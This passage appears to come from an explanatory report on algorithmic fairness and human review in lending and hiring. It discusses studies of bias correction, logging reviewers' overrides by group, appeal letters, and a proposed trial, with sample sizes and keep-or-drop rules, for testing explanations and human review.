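More seriously, no person took part in the experiment. Heidrich and colleagues simulated a user who knew every correct outcome and never missed a biased explanation. They point out that software with that information could do the job without human feedback. The experiment therefore shows that corrected explanations can improve a model, but not that reviewers would supply good corrections. It covers one dataset and one protected characteristic, and the researchers don't expect the method to handle indirect bias. For example, reversing an applicant's gender would not correct a model that penalises short residence.

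*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 58 and 66 participants, in which people without technical expertise judged whether a model's loan decisions were fair. The researchers used this feedback to retrain a shared model, as well as a personal model for each participant. A bank needs a single model for everyone, so it has to decide whose corrections count when reviewers disagree about fairness. A second person should approve corrections, and the bank should also check the retrained model's error rates in each group before using it.

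### Fairness software and human review in hiring

Developers can also reduce a model's bias with a fairness toolkit, software that measures bias and adjusts the data or the model. Christopher Harris of the University of Northern Colorado tested toolkits and human review against age bias in hiring software, first separately and then together. IEEE Computer Society's *A New Standard for Ethical Hiring* (2025) reports that the combination worked best. Harris's measures included the difference between age groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates, which is a measure of disparate impact.

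This is sometimes the most useful thing for an employer to know, but it doesn't mean the two measures are complements. Substitutes can also work best together, and the society's summary gives no figures that would show which these are. Toolkits also aren't explanations, so Harris's test is better evidence for repairing the model before reviewing its decisions than for giving reviewers explanations.

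### Override records and appeals

Reviewers can introduce their own disparities between groups, and a lender won't notice them unless it tracks overrides by group. For each reviewed case, it should record the recommendation, the final decision, the reviewer's reason, whether the reviewer opened the explanation, and any later repayment outcome.

Suppose a lender's reviewers reverse 12% of 400 refusals in group A and 5% of 400 in group B. The difference is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Reviewers may favour group A, or the model's mistakes about group A may be easier to spot. To find out, the lender can have a second reviewer reassess a random sample from both groups. It shouldn't set a target of equal reversal rates, because reviewers could meet it by reversing sound decisions. Measuring the gap requires records of reviewers' decisions, though keeping them doesn't by itself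 make decisions fairer.

A refusal letter should also help the applicant appeal. It should identify the main reasons and the records behind them, show what different facts would have changed the result, and explain how to send evidence. The appeal form should have space for circumstances that the original application couldn't capture. One banking expert told Züger and colleagues that online loan forms have no free-text field, so a customer's situation may never reach the lender in full. A reviewer who played no part in the refusal should then see the original reasons and the new evidence.

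The legal argument for usable reasons is strong, but there is little evidence on how much they raise the success rate of appeals. A lender could find out by giving every refused applicant the reasons the law requires, adding the extra details to a random half of the letters, and counting successful appeals in each group.

### A trial for a lender

Züger and colleagues recommend comparing human involvement with alternatives such as full automation, using measures beyond default rates. A lender could do this with old applications, so that no current applicant loses an explanation or a review. It would need approved applications with known repayment outcomes, including many that its present model would refuse. These applicants may differ from people it has always refused, so the results may not fully apply to them.

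Suppose 40 underwriters each judge 500 of these files, mixed into their normal work over several months. They know about the trial but not the outcomes. Everyone sees the system's recommendations, and each underwriter sees explanations for a random half of her files. Two underwriters judge each file, one with the explanation and one without, so that difficult files affect both conditions equally. The lender can measure how the system performs without review by running it on the same files. It doesn't need a condition for explanations without review, because nobody could act on the explanations.

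The lender could also have underwriters record a provisional decision first on a separately randomised half of the files. This would test the effect of deciding first without requiring more files, but the trial would be too small to detect most interactions between the order and the explanations.

Before starting, the lender fixes three outcomes:

- Errors: the share of final decisions that refuse someone who repaid or approve someone who defaulted.
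- Signed group gap: the share of good borrowers refused in group B minus the share refused in group A.
- Time: the average number of minutes per case.

The group gap determines the sample size. Of each underwriter's 500 files, 340 come from people who repaid, half of them in each group, which makes 13,600 such decisions across all underwriters. If the effect of explanations on the gap varies between underwriters with a standard deviation of 3 points, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change, by the earlier formulas. With all 20,000 decisions, and the same variation in the effect on errors, it can detect a change of about 2.4 points in the error rate. At six minutes per file, the trial takes 2,000 hours of staff time. A lender that can't spare that time could run a smaller trial of errors and time, but should say that it doesn't know the effect on the gap.

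The lender also decides in advance how much harm it will tolerate, say 2.5 points for errors and 5 points for the gap. It uses the rules below to judge explanations, by comparing reviews with and without them, and human review, by comparing reviewed decisions with the software's own. A gain or harm is "clear" if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The gap narrows when it moves closer to zero, so a change from +2 to −4 counts as harm.

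| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Clear gain on errors or the gap, with harm beyond the limit ruled out on the other | Keep |
| Clear gain on one, but harm beyond the limit still possible on the other | Change and test again |
| Clear harm on one and no clear gain on the other | Drop |
| No clear gain or harm, and gains larger than the limits ruled out on both | Drop |
| Anything else | Extend once, by a number of files fixed in advance |

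Suppose explanations lower the error rate by 3 points (interval 1.3 to 4.7) but widen the gap by 2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.5). The lender can't rule out a 5-point harm to group B, so it changes the explanations, perhaps by adding a proxy warning, and tests them again. If a safeguard passes the tests for both errors and the gap, the lender checks whether it prevents enough errors to justify the extra minutes it takes.

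Dropping a safeguard here means removing only part of it. If explanations fail in the trial, the lender removes them from the underwriter's screen but keeps the reasons in the applicant's letter. If review fails, the lender stops routine review where the law allows it but keeps appeals, because the trial doesn't test what an applicant can add to her own case.
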